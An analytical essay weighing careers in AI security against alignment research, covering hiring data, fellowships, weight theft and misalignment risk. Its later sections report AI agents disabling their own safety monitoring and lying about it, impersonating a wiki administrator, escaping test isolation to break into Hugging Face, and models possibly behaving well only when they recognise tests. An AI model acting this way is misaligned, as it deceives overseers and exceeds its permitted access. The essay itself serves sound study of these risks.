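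Alignment research can also make AI more capable, and how much this matters depends partly on how many people work on each. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 50,000 on capabilities. A newcomer whose work helps both equally adds 0.1% to the alignment effort and 0.002% to the capabilities effort. If safety depends on alignment keeping pace with capabilities, the newcomer has probably helped. This reasoning fails for a rare discovery that speeds up the whole industry, as training on human feedback did. A commenter on *The Alignment Trap* worries little about such effects because they expect at least one developer to increase its models' abilities about as fast as it can anyway.

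*The Alignment Trap* is about alignment as a path to power. An AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a would-be dictator than one that might refuse, so success in alignment could concentrate power, just as strong security could. The two effects combine in Kokotajlo's secret project. If its AI turned out to be aligned, the few people in control could tell it to help them take over the government. Researchers could try to prevent this by training models to refuse such orders, even from their makers. They would have to do this deliberately, because an AI that simply does what its developer intends would not protect against a developer who wants to seize power.

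Ellen also complained that safety research makes careless companies look responsible, which helps them recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and attract customers. Benjamin Hilton, replying for 80,000 Hours, disagreed that safety research at these companies does net harm. He thought that even a non-safety job there could be the best career step for some people. Another commenter argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still get most of the reputational benefit.

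Ellen answered that people should not treat this as a purely individual choice. If career advisers stopped recommending these companies, a whole community would notice. This argument applies better to advisers than to a single applicant, whose refusal would attract little attention. But an applicant's replaceability reduces the good they can claim to do as well as the harm.

These objections apply to security engineers too. They protect the investment of a company that may be building something dangerous, and a good security record reassures customers and officials. They may also find it harder than alignment researchers do to avoid working for such companies. Chaver calls security work at a frontier developer the most direct way to tackle the shortlist, though there is important work elsewhere, especially on protections that companies will need later. Alignment researchers can study open-weight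 models at a university or an independent organisation. Anyone who thinks working for a frontier developer does net harm therefore has another reason to choose alignment.

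## The case that skills, mentors and openings decide

A third view is that the better field depends on the person, because the good people do varies more within each field than between them. Even if the average newcomer did twice as much good in security as in alignment, someone who would be five times as productive in alignment as in security would still do more good there.

80,000 Hours leans toward this view in its 2026 review, which gives separate advice to experienced security professionals and to beginners. The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in an older interview that 80,000 Hours republished in 2025. When students ask him for the best way into computer security, he tells them not to use the word "best". He says they will do more good in work that excites them than in a supposedly better job that makes them miserable.

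Nobody has measured how much good individual engineers and researchers do, so the evidence for this view is indirect. It concerns whom employers can find, who can train newcomers and how many jobs are open.

### Two people and two posts

Comparative advantage means being better suited to one kind of work than to another, relative to the other people available. In this example, Ana and Ben are the only candidates for one alignment post and one security post. The numbers are invented and represent the units of harm each person would prevent in a year.

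| | Alignment post | Security post |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 12 | 10 |
| Ben | 9 | 3 |

Ana is better than Ben at both jobs, and she is better at alignment than at security. If she takes the alignment post, Ben has to take the security post, and together they prevent 15 units. If Ana takes the security post instead, they prevent 19. She should go into security, because working there rather than in alignment reduces what she prevents by only 2 units, while it would reduce what Ben prevents by 6.

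The answer also depends on which jobs are open. If the alignment team had room for both Ana and Ben, and a third person could do the security job as well as Ana, both should go into alignment. So Ana can't work out her comparative advantage from her skills alone. She also needs to know roughly who else is applying and what they would do if she took the job.

Under an opposing rule, people start with the most important field and leave it only for good reason, such as evidence that their better fit for another field outweighs the gap in importance. For example, if alignment research is more than ten times as valuable as policy work, someone who could add 0.01% to the alignment effort should prefer that to adding 0.1% to the policy effort. The rule also guards against giving up too early. People often compare themselves with the experts they know, decide they could never be good enough, and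 settle for something they already do well without trying the harder field for even a few months.

One advocate of the rule used it to argue that the largest share of early-career effective altruists should at least try technical safety research. In May 2023 the advocate kept the rule but withdrew that conclusion, because governance now seemed more tractable and alignment research less so. The advocate instead recommended that most of them work on AI governance, except those with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for something else.

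The rule works well when the gap between fields is ten to one, but nobody has shown that security and alignment are that far apart. If the gap is two to one, an ordinary difference in skill can make the lower-ranked field the better choice. The rule is also more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what she is good at than to someone who has spent ten years in one profession.

### What security employers struggle to find

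Zabel and Muehlhauser gave several reasons why Open Philanthropy had still not filled its security post by 2019. Good candidates could run large teams elsewhere for six- or seven-figure pay, while Open Philanthropy offered an unusual role with less prestige. Its staff knew too little about security to judge applicants well. They were also wary of giving a new hire access to sensitive information and of pressuring the organisations they funded to work with that person.

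Some of these problems came from the employer rather than from a shortage of people. One reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than other hiring. But Open Philanthropy wanted someone who could think through unfamiliar threats, possibly including targeted attacks by states, and such people are much rarer than consultants who can set up encryption on a cloud server.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he had never seen a hiring nightmare like the one in security. One security professional laughed when he asked for help finding candidates, because everyone was asking and all the good people already had well-paid, exciting jobs. Karnofsky also doubted that a company could get strong security by hiring the best people at the last moment, because a security team has to shape a company's habits and systems over several years.

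A grantmaker's difficulties in 2018 are weak evidence about a frontier developer today. Anthropic's security team had grown quickly by 2024, so a company with money and interesting work can hire. But 80,000 Hours' 2026 review still describes AI security as short of people, above all in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. The field has far more junior than senior people. It is especially hard to find people with both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning.

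According to the review, the AI half of that combination is easier to acquire. A security engineer needs mostly conceptual knowledge of AI, which she can teach herself or learn on the job. It takes much more practice to learn to look at a system the way an attacker does. DasSarma, who ran Anthropic's computer systems, similarly said that software engineers sometimes find machine learning fairly easy to pick up compared with the engineering problems they already solve.

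Chaver has a more specific list of the people the field most needs:

- mid-career security engineers from frontier developers, the largest cloud companies or national security work
- people who have worked in depth on machine-learning systems, especially the infrastructure and hardware
- people who can write technical standards or persuade companies and governments to adopt them
- founders and leaders who can start new projects

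Chaver helped with the review, so the two assessments are not independent. Both rest on judgement rather than a count of vacancies and applicants.

Some of the work on Chaver's list has no obvious employer. Policy research groups such as RAND can take on more people, but outside the frontier developers there are often no organisations to turn these groups' proposals into working technology. An engineer with the right skills may therefore have to found one, which requires quite different abilities from engineering.

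### What the job advertisements show

*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by Weronika Zurek (2026), analysed three years of advertisements for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board labels each job with the main skills it needs. Six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, accounted for 645 of the advertisements. Of these, 314 were labelled with information security, 239 with research, and only 52 with both. Across all employers, research was more common than information security, appearing in 43% of advertisements compared with 19%.

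These figures suggest that a security specialist has more openings at the large AI companies, and a researcher has more elsewhere. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and many posts never appear on any public board. The number of advertisements also doesn't show how hard the jobs are to fill, because a company could advertise thirty security posts and fill them all within a month.

Barnes (2025) asked more directly about shortages in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*. The 38 respondents, who ran leading organisations in the field, had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. They did not list security specialists, perhaps because many of these organisations are small research groups or think tanks that need few security staff. A security engineer would probably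 find much more demand at a frontier developer than at a typical AI safety charity.

### Learning security in an ordinary job

People can learn security outside the AI safety field. Zabel and Muehlhauser suggested joining a top security team at Google or another large technology company, or perhaps a government agency such as the NSA in the United States or GCHQ in Britain. Some of these employers offer graduate training to people with a technical background.

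Employers differ in what they teach. DasSarma expects more mentorship at a company like Google. But its engineers have already solved many of the hard problems, so a newcomer may learn more about building systems from scratch at a startup. A commenter on Zabel and Muehlhauser's post liked specialist security firms because their staff deal with real attackers and learn to break into systems themselves. The commenter doubted that junior government jobs offered good mentorship, but government work can lead to a security clearance and classified knowledge of how states attack.

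Schneier described hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs in the United States alone, with companies hiring people with general skills and training them at work. That was before AI could do much of the junior work, but security still has the advantage that ordinary employers pay for training and have far more experienced staff to provide it than the AI safety field does.

Someone who trains this way may spend years protecting online shops or banks before working on the dangers of AI, and may never make the switch. Zabel and Muehlhauser recommended the path only to people who could accept the risk of not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years. Those who don't find one still have a well-paid profession.

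The 80,000 Hours review warns that many AI security organisations are small and employ few people with practical security experience. Newcomers may get little feedback and have to set their own direction, which suits a senior engineer much better than someone who still needs mentoring.

### Places and mentors in alignment research

Alignment has no comparable outside industry to train its researchers. Universities and AI companies teach machine learning, but most people learn alignment research itself from someone already doing it, and fellowships have become the usual way to meet that person. One of the best documented is MATS, in Berkeley. Its summer 2026 programme, the largest to date, had 120 places and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

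MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the programme's 2,203 applicants (5.7%) received an offer. Applicants could choose more than one track, so the same person can appear in several rows of its table.

| Track | Applicants | Reached the last stage | Received an offer | Share with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
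| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Compute infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Compute infrastructure was the track closest to security, and its applicants had the lowest success rate. Some of the six who received offers may have gone to work on something else, because they had also chosen other tracks.

MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams, each run by a mentor or small group, by subject and leaves out those closed to empirical researchers. Two security streams drew 142 applicants in the last stage and shortlisted 4 (2.8%). Thirteen streams on control and oversight shortlisted 9.4% of their applicants, and eight on interpretability shortlisted 6.8%. Part of the difference is that interpretability applicants had eight chances of being chosen, compared with two for security applicants. The security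 figure could also change a lot from year to year because only four people were shortlisted.

The field could still be short of security people despite the low success rate, because anyone interested could tick the box for compute infrastructure, while mentors want applicants with real skill. MATS's *Systems Security*, which describes the autumn 2026 track, calls for depth in an area such as security engineering, cryptography or chips, with machine-learning expertise preferred but not required. Earlier fellows came from corporate security teams, chip design and government security work.

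Competition has grown in alignment too. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 over four successive programmes. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment from MATS's leadership, puts the acceptance rate at 33% in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025.

Other fellowships offer more places. SPAR, a part-time, remote programme that pairs beginners with mentors for three months, offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, some of them in security. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* advertises a full-time programme from September 2026 to February 2027, on topics including alignment, control and model evaluation. Anthropic's fellowship programme has five tracks, including AI safety and AI security. It doesn't require a PhD, published papers or machine learning experience,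 as USC Viterbi notes, but applicants need to program well in Python.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships this year, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. It found very few programmes that train people for AI security. Starting more security programmes would probably do a lot of good, but how much depends on how AI changes security work.

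There are far fewer entry-level jobs than people finishing fellowships. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count leaves out frontier developers and unadvertised jobs, so the real choice is wider, but four openings are very few for some two thousand new fellows.

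Graduates of the best-known programmes still do well. More than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety, according to Constellation, and MATS reports a similar figure for its fellows up to 2024. But these programmes select talented and determined people, many of whom might have found jobs anyway. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist, criticises the field for funding them on a large scale without knowing whether they work.

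### How replaceable is a new fellow?

In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, and the 63 who did not receive an offer went on a waiting list. If a successful applicant had gone into security instead, someone on that list, whom a mentor also wanted, could have become a fellow in their place. The alignment field would then have lost only the difference between what the two would have contributed.

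That difference is hard to predict. MATS (2026) compared past fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. Information in the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the programme. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who would get in but had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The comparison covers only people MATS admitted, so the test may still be good at screening out weak applicants.

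This is a problem for the third view. If people differ as much as it supposes, those who choose fellows detect only a small part of the difference in advance. Applicants may be no better at judging their own fit. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that someone is unsuited to alignment research, particularly near the cutoff. SPAR tells unsuccessful applicants that mentors often have more strong candidates than places, so the gap between accepted and rejected applicants can be small.

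People are harder to replace when employers would rather leave a post empty than lower their standard. If a junior fellow declines a place, someone on the waiting list can take it, but an unusual job that a senior security engineer turns down, such as the one at Open Philanthropy, may stay unfilled for a year or more. This argument is about seniority at least as much as choice of field, because senior alignment researchers are also hard to find.

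### What scarce mentors do to the value of each newcomer

MATS Research, which runs the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025. Many had money to grow but too few senior people to supervise new staff. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers. Employers therefore look for people who need little guidance, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate than to a degree or a published paper. MATS Research trains researchers, so it has an interest in finding a shortage of training, but the senior titles in the June vacancies fit its account.

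An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a junior researcher produces 1 unit of useful work a year with supervision and 0.2 without it, while a senior researcher working alone produces 3. If the senior researcher spends a third of her time supervising three juniors who would otherwise have nobody, she produces 2 units and raises the juniors' output by 2.4, so her total contribution rises from 3 to 4.4. Another junior who arrives when every supervisor is busy either adds 0.2 or takes a supervised place from someone else and adds only the difference between the two juniors' output.

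So a shortage of mentors raises the value of a senior entrant and lowers that of a junior one, but only if the senior person is willing to supervise and good at it, and the employer is free to hire the juniors. Some of the larger organisations in the interviews could not get approval for more posts, even though they had people able to supervise more staff.

Willing mentors are not always scarce. MATS accepted everyone who applied to be a mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme. It may have judged the others too weak, or it may have lacked money and places for their fellows. If it lacked money and places, another good mentor would add less than the example suggests, and a donor might add more.

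*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes one kind of mentor, the research manager, as especially hard to find. Research managers help other people plan and finish their work, and the paper notes that a great one doesn't have to be a great researcher. An experienced manager from another technical field might therefore do more good by supporting five alignment researchers than by becoming one.

In security, how much a senior engineer adds by mentoring a junior one depends on what the junior still has to learn. Ordinary companies can teach her to protect a network or respond to an intrusion, so a senior AI security engineer adds little by teaching those skills. Few people outside the field can teach her to guard model weights in a data centre or contain a misaligned AI, so the time a senior engineer spends supervising that work is very hard to replace.

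A newcomer's low value today can also understate her long-term value, because she may be mentoring others in five years. Whether that helps depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives and how much of the work people still do by then.

### Three people choosing

The security engineer with ten years' experience protecting cloud computers has the clearest choice. She is close to the top of Chaver's list, and 80,000 Hours advises people like her to apply at once, because they can learn what they need to know about AI as they go. In alignment research she would start from a much weaker position. When MATS shortlisted empirical researchers in summer 2026, it based half of each applicant's score on research skills, and reduced that half by up to 40% if the applicant's experience was far from the proposed work.

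Which security job she takes still matters a great deal. At a frontier developer with many good applicants, she may add little more than the next candidate would have. Zabel and Muehlhauser expected her to do a lot of good if she was better than her replacement or understood the dangers of AI better, for example by paying more attention to attacks by states. She might find a rarer opening with the SL5 Task Force, which plans to build a prototype data centre with frontier developers this year. It is named after RAND's highest security level, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. According to MATS, its SL5 stream suits strong engineers who want to lead research or an organisation.

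If she dislikes conventional security work, AI control is a better route into alignment than interpretability. The MATS streams on control and oversight tended to favour strong software engineers, while those on interpretability favoured mathematics. Control also directly uses her habit of asking how a system could fail.

An experienced machine-learning researcher usually has the advantage in alignment instead. If he can choose a promising question and pursue it without much guidance, he has what alignment employers find hardest to hire, and he could soon supervise others. MATS Research calls this judgement about what to study "research taste" and considers it perhaps the hardest skill to develop. His best openings are mainly in research posts, because frontier developers tend to fill jobs building safety methods into products with their own engineers, who already know the company's code.

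A machine-learning researcher who became a security engineer would have to give up much of his existing advantage and spend years acquiring another. The exception is a researcher who has built the systems that train and run large models. Chaver wants people with that experience in security, and someone who knows how engineers use model weights every day can help design protections that don't stop those engineers from working. Both kinds of people are called machine-learning researchers, so the label alone doesn't show which field suits someone.

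Both fields are hard for a new graduate to enter. Alignment fellowships reject most applicants, but applying takes little effort compared with years of training, and those who are accepted can test their ability within months. Some employers told MATS Research, however, that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision.

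A first job in ordinary security is a slower route into AI, but it comes with a salary, experienced colleagues and a profession she can keep. For a quicker route, 80,000 Hours suggests becoming expert in one small area, such as a particular way of verifying hardware or a technique for controlling AI, and applying to the same fellowships. Outside technical research, she may need less preparation than she fears. Several of the leaders in Barnes's survey thought a short course or fellowship on AI safety could be enough for someone with talent or one to three years of relevant experience.

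The graduate also has the most reason to care which field is more important, because she has little experience to give up in either and may not yet know which work she would do better. The engineer would have to believe that alignment was far more valuable before giving up ten years of experience, and the researcher would have to believe the same about security.

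## How much of the danger runs through theft and how much through misalignment

Nobody has a reliable estimate of whether theft or misalignment is more likely to cause a disaster. In September, Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. They struggle to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. The risk from theft is no easier to estimate, because successful spies keep their thefts secret.

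She can at least work out what would have to go wrong.

| | The AI does what its user wants | The AI acts on goals nobody intended |
|---|---|---|
| The user has a right to the model | The owner or a customer uses it to do harm | The developer loses control of it |
| The user stole the model | The thief uses it to do harm | The thief loses control of it |

Protecting weights reduces the dangers from stolen models (the bottom row), and alignment research reduces those from misaligned models (the right-hand column). Both reduce the danger that someone steals a model and then loses control of it. Neither, as usually practised, stops a company's leaders from using an obedient model to seize power.

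### What a thief gains

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for dangerous requests, screen the answers and close accounts. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on protecting model weights, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that a developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can also cheaply train away the model's refusals, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2. The thief still needs chips, some machine learning expertise and perhaps details of the model's design, all of which a state could get more easily than a gang.

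A rival company or state might steal the model to catch up. Nevo thought a theft could put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. The thief would also learn something about how to build such models, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND, 2026).

Someone who steals a recent model also gets help with building the next one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, with AI's help in research probably causing most of the acceleration.

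A careless thief would run the model without the developer's precautions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on those precautions to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They include automated monitoring of how staff use the models, reviews of code changes, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach). None of these come with the weights, so a model that poses little danger at Anthropic could be much more dangerous elsewhere. Anthropic also lists the security of its weights among the precautions, so its case on misalignment depends partly on its security team.

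### How long the advantage lasts

Preventing a theft denies the thief the model's capabilities only until they can get an equally good model another way. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and in September anyone can download an equally capable one. A thief who copies the first model in March gains six months. If better security delays the theft until July, it takes away four of those months, and even perfect security can take away only the full six.

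Real gaps are about this long. The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and run it out of the developer's sight, as a thief could with a stolen model. Once one of these open-weight models can help someone make a particular weapon, guarding closed models with the same ability does little to stop that person.

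Distillation can shorten the gap. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's outputs and so copies some of that model's abilities without taking its weights. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an industrial scale (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

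People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Neither view suggests that American companies stay ahead by guarding their weights. The official's view implies that rivals are catching up mainly by using services the companies sell, while the other implies that much of their progress also comes from other things, such as their own research.

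Some security work, such as spotting networks of fake accounts or limiting how much one customer can extract, can slow distillation. This work falls under controlling who may use a model, which Chaver's shortlist lists separately from protecting weights. An engineer who wants to preserve a company's lead might therefore do more good monitoring customer accounts than guarding servers.

Leaked research ideas also help rivals catch up. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. If training costs fell at the same rate, a model that cost $200 million to train would cost $100 million eight months later and $25 million after two years. Only people who know the new methods get these savings, so a leak could give a rival years of progress.

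Ideas are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a limited number of secure servers, but its ideas are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. The RAND team identified 44 ways to obtain them. The experts it consulted thought that even amateurs could easily exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or splitting up information so that few people know everything. The lower levels of protection are close to ordinary good practice, but the highest could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to. These measures would probably disrupt research more than guarding weights does. They could also keep alignment researchers from seeing the models they need to examine, which was Kokotajlo's objection to secret projects.

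### When a few months matter

A short lead is valuable if someone has a specific use for it, as Anthropic's partners did in the weeks before Mythos's public release. A thief who copied the model at the start of that period could have attacked systems that nobody had repaired yet.

Nevo worried most about people who want to use a model for something terrible. They don't need the newest model, so a stolen one is still useful to them after the developer has a better one a few months later. The benefit of preventing a theft depends on when everyone else will be able to get the dangerous ability. If that is six months away, preventing the theft gives governments and hospitals up to six months to prepare. If they don't use that time, the harm may only be delayed.

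The faster AI improves, the more a lead of a given length is worth. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete with a 50% success rate now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer six months ahead has models that can handle tasks about three times as long as its rivals' can. If the doubling took a year, the tasks would be only 1.4 times as long.

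The leader might pull further ahead once AI systems do most AI research. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) wrote that METR's findings made him think it much more likely that AI would soon fully automate this research. He only moderately raised his estimate of the chance that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it. If progress does keep accelerating, stealing the leader's model at the right moment would change the race far more than the same theft would today.

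Weight security is especially valuable for models that developers use only internally. Competitors can't distil a model whose outputs they never see, and there may be no open-weight model as good. To get the same abilities early, they would have to steal the weights or learn the methods. A security engineer therefore does more good by protecting a company's strongest unreleased model than by protecting one that has been on sale for six months.

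Misalignment has no similar time limit. A developer can lose control of its own model even if every rival has one just as good. One company's success at alignment doesn't automatically make other companies' models safe, but the company can easily publish a good method for the others to use. Guarding one company's weights does much less for the others, as Karnofsky argued, so alignment research has the advantage when several developers have similarly capable models.

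### What attackers have reached so far

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights. Two cases in October show what else attackers can reach or try to reach.

AI agents run by the security startup Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.) The fullest account, based on the Washington Post's reporting, is *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). The agents exploited flaws in other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and reached meeting notes, salary details and staff chats about advanced models.

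Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached Anthropic's model weights, AI system code or customer conversations. It said Cathedral had first tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Cathedral, which sells security tools, replied that it had looked at as little data as possible. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

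The intrusion is some evidence that Anthropic protects its weights better than its office software. That is less reassuring about its research ideas, because Cathedral reached chats, which are one of the places where RAND expects such ideas to leak.

The other case involves an insider. On 9 October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI employee arrested...*). The engineer has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, though a hidden microphone would be more useful for stealing plans and ideas than weights.

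Insiders can also leak the weights. Nevo gives the example of 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 98% chance of never leaking them. If they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks is about 36%. He argues that most companies could not be even that confident in 50 people, since the weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and someone might bribe or blackmail the staff.

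The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is weak evidence that none has happened. Ladish said in 2024, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that he expected attackers had already stolen some. He was guessing and named no case, but he pointed out that most of the targets in leaked records from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, never appeared in public reports of hacking. Nevo describes the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers probably working for Russian intelligence used a tampered software update to enter more than 200 organisations and went unnoticed for about 14 months.

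Chinese companies' published models are still behind the American ones, which is weak evidence that none of those companies has openly used a stolen American model. It is almost no evidence about whether a spy agency has a stolen copy for its own use.

### What AI systems have done so far

There is much more public evidence of AI systems going beyond what their developers allowed. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*). In one incident, agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. According to a sceptical Techdirt article (Moody, 2026), they posed as the wiki's administrator by using an account name with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as the Latin one.

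On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases that bear more directly on containment, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, but had no satisfying explanation (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

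Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as a result of the faulty set-up rather than evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to a critic whose list Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The faulty set-up doesn't settle whether the models should have noticed that the systems were real and stopped.

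None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and Anthropic still rates the risk of one from misalignment as low, though its rating has risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible" for models in use in summer 2025. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

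METR published its review of the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

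Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain their doubts. The company considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that shows up in most situations but has gone unnoticed. It bases this on four weaker claims, drawn from experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each claim on its own makes hidden misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can make a strong case, but only if they don't share a flaw. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could undermine several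 of the four at once. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

The reviewers' main reason for calling the risk low also gets weaker as models improve. METR had much fuller access to Anthropic's data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-driven research by the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models become capable of causing a catastrophe before anyone can show that they are aligned or contained, METR's reason for agreeing will no longer apply.

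### A break-in that both fields claim

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and the outside world. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to find out how OpenAI would score the test.

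An alignment researcher would see this as a failure of training, because the agents pursued a good result in ways their developer never intended. A security engineer would see it as a failure of isolation and monitoring, because agents in a properly closed environment could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. Both would be right, and either kind of work might have prevented the break-in.

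Adding up the separate benefits of the two fields would overstate what they can achieve together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that agents attempt a break-in and a 50% chance that their isolation fails if they do. The chance of a break-in is then 10%. Better training that halves the chance of an attempt would cut this to 5%, and so would better isolation that halves the chance of failure. Both together would cut it to 2.5%, which removes three quarters of the risk, whereas adding the two separate reductions would imply that they remove all of it.

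Better isolation also protects against agents whose training has gone wrong in ways nobody has noticed. But a developer can't fully isolate an agent whose job is to send emails or work on customers' computers, so in ordinary use the agent's goals matter more. Better defences at Hugging Face might also have stopped the attack, and they would have helped against human hackers.

### What the incidents cannot show

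These cases show that agents can do unauthorised things without any human attacker, that skilled companies can fail to isolate them, and that companies may find out late. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. Earlier that year, METR (2026) had agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based partly on weeks of public use without major incidents. The January incident doesn't contradict METR, because it happened in a test rather than in public use, but it does show that the known record was incomplete.

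It is hard to turn such incidents into a rate. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe beyond the same four. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look. In most of the rest, the model probably had no chance to enter anyone's system, so four in 481 million probably understates how often a model does so when it can.

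The number of published cases is also a poor guide to which company has the worse models, or whether misalignment is a greater danger than theft. A company that searches harder and publishes more will seem to have more trouble. Misalignment is also easier to detect than theft, because developers can read their own agents' transcripts, while a spy tries to leave no trace. Companies don't publish everything promptly either. Moody notes that OpenAI had apparently known about the wiki incident for months before it became public.

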